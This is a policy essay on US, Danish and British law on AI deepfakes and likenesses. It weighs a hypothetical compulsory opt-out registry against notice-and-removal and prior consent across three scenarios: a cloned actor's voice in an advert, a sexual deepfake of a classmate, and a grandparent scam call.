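American states already protect likenesses to very different degrees. Tennessee's ELVIS Act has covered AI imitations of anyone's voice since July 2024, and California regulates contracts that let studios replicate performers, according to Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026). Some states have no strong statute. Matthew McConaughey has registered elements of his voice and likeness as federal trademarks, and Taylor Swift has made similar filings, but Fenwick doubts that trademark law offers enough protection.

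The committee's text of the NO FAKES Act would preserve claims under state digital-replica laws that existed on 2 January 2025, so Tennessee's law would survive. It would also preserve state laws on sexual and election-related replicas. These provisions conflict with Fenwick's expectation that the Act will replace most of this patchwork.

Minnesota's law goes further upstream than any of these, letting the state fine technology companies that enable users to create nude images of real people. A federal judge let the state enforce it while a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI proceeded (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). A month later, an appeals court temporarily blocked it (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

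A Danish bill introduced on 8 October 2026 would protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reports that the bill would ban sharing lifelike imitations of a person without consent, but still needed parliament's approval when it was introduced. Because the bill would require prior consent, people would not have to join a list to be protected. Olson's *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026) presents the right as a tool that individuals can use to get platforms to take fakes down under the EU's Digital Services Act.

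People in Britain have no general right to their own image. CMS explains that performers' rights are tied to recordings of a performance, so they may not cover new audio made with a cloned voice. "Passing off", a claim against false endorsement, helps celebrities but rarely the general public. In March 2026 the government proposed to explore options, including a possible new right over digital replicas.

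### Testing a compulsory registry

None of the laws above makes a company check a list of people who refuse. Suppose a new law did, and that large AI providers, social platforms and advertising companies had to refuse any request or upload that matched a registered person. The share of unwanted replicas it would prevent is roughly

share prevented = r × q × m × (1 − d)

where r is the share of victims who have registered, q is the share of fakes that reach a gatekeeper that checks, m is the chance that the check recognises the person, and d is the share of refused makers who succeed some other way.

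The evidence on q is thin. xAI's lawsuit shows that the market for undressing tools isn't limited to obscure websites. Consumer Reports found weak consent checks in voice-cloning products, so someone who wants to clone a voice doesn't need an obscure tool either. Neither source shows how many offenders use well-known services. But the three cases below differ so much in the other factors that their ranking doesn't depend on an exact figure for q.

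### An actor's voice in an advertisement

A supplement company might clone a well-known actor's voice to praise a pill. The advertisement goes through a voice-cloning service and then an advertising company, and customers pay through a card company. If the seller is an established business, a registry check would probably work, because the actor's agent will have registered him and the seller has an address and assets. But such a business already risks a lawsuit in states like Tennessee, so the registry would mostly prevent it from claiming ignorance.

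A fraudster abroad doesn't fear a lawsuit, and can clone an actor's voice with a tool that doesn't check a registry. He still has to buy advertising space that many people will see, so the company selling that space is a more useful checkpoint than the toolmaker. The FTC warned consumers in August 2026 that social platforms don't always vet advertisers thoroughly. In September it asked for comments on whether to act against ad-optimisation practices that may help impersonation scams, according to Newsroom America. The rule it might amend covers impersonation of governments and businesses, so an actor would benefit only indirectly.

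Voice matching makes too many mistakes to check every advertisement against millions of registered people. An advertising company could instead require each advertiser to name the person whose voice it uses and provide the signed licence. To catch advertisers who lie, the company could compare the voice with a short list of the people fraudsters imitate most. With 1,000 voices on the list and a false match rate of one in 10,000 per comparison, the check would wrongly flag about one advertisement in ten. Reviewers might cope with that, because there are far fewer advertisements than ordinary posts.

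### A sexual deepfake of a private person

A student uploads a classmate's photograph to an app that produces fake nudes and sends the result to a group chat. This involves the app's provider and a messaging service, and may also involve an app store and a payment company. The classmate probably isn't on any registry, since she had no reason to expect this. If sign-up rates were similar to DROP's, about one victim in 50 would be registered.

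The provider can refuse to undress anybody without knowing who is in the photograph. This protects unregistered people and avoids false matches between faces. Minnesota's law aimed to make providers do this. The NO FAKES Act might not cover an app that undresses people in any photograph, because the act applies to products designed to imitate "specifically identified" people. A court could read that phrase more broadly.

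If the student uses an open-weight model on his own computer, only the messaging service could still be made to check the registry. It could compare the picture with the whole registry, but it would have to scan everyone's private pictures to do so. Otherwise, the person pictured has to rely on the Take It Down Act, under which the picture may circulate for two days or more before the service removes it.

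### A family-emergency call

A caller copies a young man's voice from a video he posted, then rings his grandmother, pretending to be him, and says he has been arrested and needs money. Of the companies involved, only the voice-cloning service, if the caller uses one, sees that a voice is being copied. The phone company sees a number but doesn't listen to the call, and the bank sees only a transfer. The imitation is never posted on a platform, so the family has nothing to report for removal.

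The grandson would have had to register his own voice to protect his grandmother, and few people would think of that. Even then, a caller refused by one voice-cloning service could try another, or skip the clone and pretend to cry over a poor connection. This kind of fraud is older than voice cloning and doesn't always need a good imitation.

The sponsors of the NO FAKES Act present it as a defence against scammers (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). It would help against a fake celebrity endorsement that stays online, but it would do little about a private call in a cloned voice, because it mainly imposes liability for making replicas public and its notices go to online services. A bank that delayed large transfers to new recipients would probably protect the person called better, and it wouldn't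 have to recognise a voice.

### What the three cases add up to

The figures below are invented, apart from the 2% sign-up, which is close to DROP's.

| Case | Victims registered (r) | Fakes that reach a check (q) | Person recognised (m) | Refused makers who give up (1 − d) | Prevented | Prevented if everyone registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's voice in an advertisement | 90% | 80% | 90% | 70% | 45% | 50% |
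| Sexual deepfake of a private person | 2% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.5% | 23% |
| Family-emergency call | 2% | 30% | 80% | 10% | 0.05% | 2% |

For the sexual deepfake, the main obstacle is that almost no victims have registered. A publicity campaign that raised sign-up from 2% to 50% would increase the share of deepfakes prevented to about 11%, and protecting everyone by default would increase it to 23% without a campaign. For the emergency call, even universal registration barely helps, because refused callers have so many other options. The actor, who already has an agent, a union and a lawyer, does best on every measure.

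### Ways round the check

When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider is there to check the registry. A developer could build a check into the software, but the user could remove it, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. A law can still deter sites from distributing tools made to imitate particular people. It can also apply when somebody posts a fake, since the platform receives the finished file whatever tool made it. A fake that the maker keeps private, or sends straight to the victim as a threat, may never reach a company that checks the registry.

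Services based abroad would escape less completely, because a website that wants American customers needs a way to collect money and usually needs search results or advertisements to bring people in. Regulators could tell payment companies and app stores to drop services that don't check the registry. However, the owners could return under new names, as the owners of removed phone companies can, and a free service has no payments to cut off.

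A check on the written request fails if the user describes a person without naming them. The provider would then also have to check uploaded photographs and finished pictures, which would produce the false matches described earlier.

An opt-out registry does not cover people who never register, so imitating them requires no evasion. Unlike the other gaps, the law can close this one by changing the default from opt-out to opt-in.

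### Parody and politics

A registry that blocks every match would also block satire, news and criticism. Free-speech groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked the Judiciary Committee's leaders not to advance the NO FAKES Act in its current form. CMS reports that Senator Cruz gave the example of Spencer Pratt, a former reality-television star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles with AI-generated videos of himself as Batman and Luke Skywalker. This is a weak objection to a likeness law, because Pratt could permit the use of his own face. A video that puts his opponent in a Joker costume would be a much harder case.

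Supporters can reply that the bill excludes such uses. Its exceptions cover news, documentaries, commentary, scholarship, satire and parody, but none applies to sexually explicit replicas. It also excuses a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who isn't publicly known or whose likeness has no commercial value. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice, or sends one without considering the exceptions in good faith, would owe at least $25,000. Users could file a counter-notice if a site removed their video.

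These protections are weaker in practice than they look. The user must sign the counter-notice in front of a notary and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, so satirists can't file one anonymously. The site doesn't have to restore the video, and if it chooses to, it must wait at least 14 days. If a site removes a parody of a candidate ten days before an election, it can't restore the video until at least four days after the vote.

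Sites would also have a financial reason to remove doubtful videos. Leaving up a replica that a court later finds unlawful could cost a site $25,000 or more, while the bill sets no penalty for removing a lawful parody. The bill reduces damages for a site that reasonably believed a video wasn't a replica, but not for one that knew it was a replica and reasonably believed it was satire.

A compulsory check before generation would harm satire more than removal after a notice. The provider would have to judge a joke from a one-line request, before the image existed, and the public would never learn what it had refused. The simplest answer is to limit compulsory checks to advertising and sexual images, where parody is a less common defence, so that a cartoonist could still draw any politician, including those on the registry.

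Even a narrow rule can face a constitutional challenge. xAI argues that Minnesota's law restricts protected speech, and the state replies that the law is narrowly tailored to non-consensual sexual images, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt has no sympathy for xAI or for undressing apps, but he calls the law badly drafted and far too broad. Since he objects to the drafting, a more precise ban might survive a challenge.

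### Registry, removal or prior consent

| | Compulsory opt-out registry | Notice and removal | Prior consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | People who have signed up | Anyone who finds the fake | Everyone |
| When it acts | Before or at publication | After publication | Before the fake exists, if the provider obeys |
| What the company must recognise | One person among millions | A particular file | Whether a real person appears, and whether that person agreed |
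| Lawful uses at risk | Satire of registered people | Satire that somebody reports | Satire, and harmless pictures of friends and family |

Notice and removal is the easiest approach to operate, because the victim tells the company which file to look at. It is a sensible minimum for anything posted publicly. Its weakness is delay, which does the most damage when people who matter to the victim see the picture in the first hour.

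Prior consent works best for private people. A service that animates only its users' own faces, or refuses to make nudes of real people, protects the classmate without her having to register. But requiring consent also restricts harmless uses. A man who wants to turn a photograph of his late father into a short film for the family would need an exception, or a rule about who can consent for the dead. An opt-out registry would let him go ahead unless somebody had objected.

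Both systems need a way to confirm that a permission is genuine, and a registry could be more useful for that than for recording refusals. Venable describes the Human Consent Registry as a single place where studios and platforms could look up permissions. But a studio that finds a green ("allowed") entry would still need a contract, because the NO FAKES Act would require a signed licence with a reasonably specific description of the use. For a similar reason, French senators rejected a central list of people who agree to sales calls.
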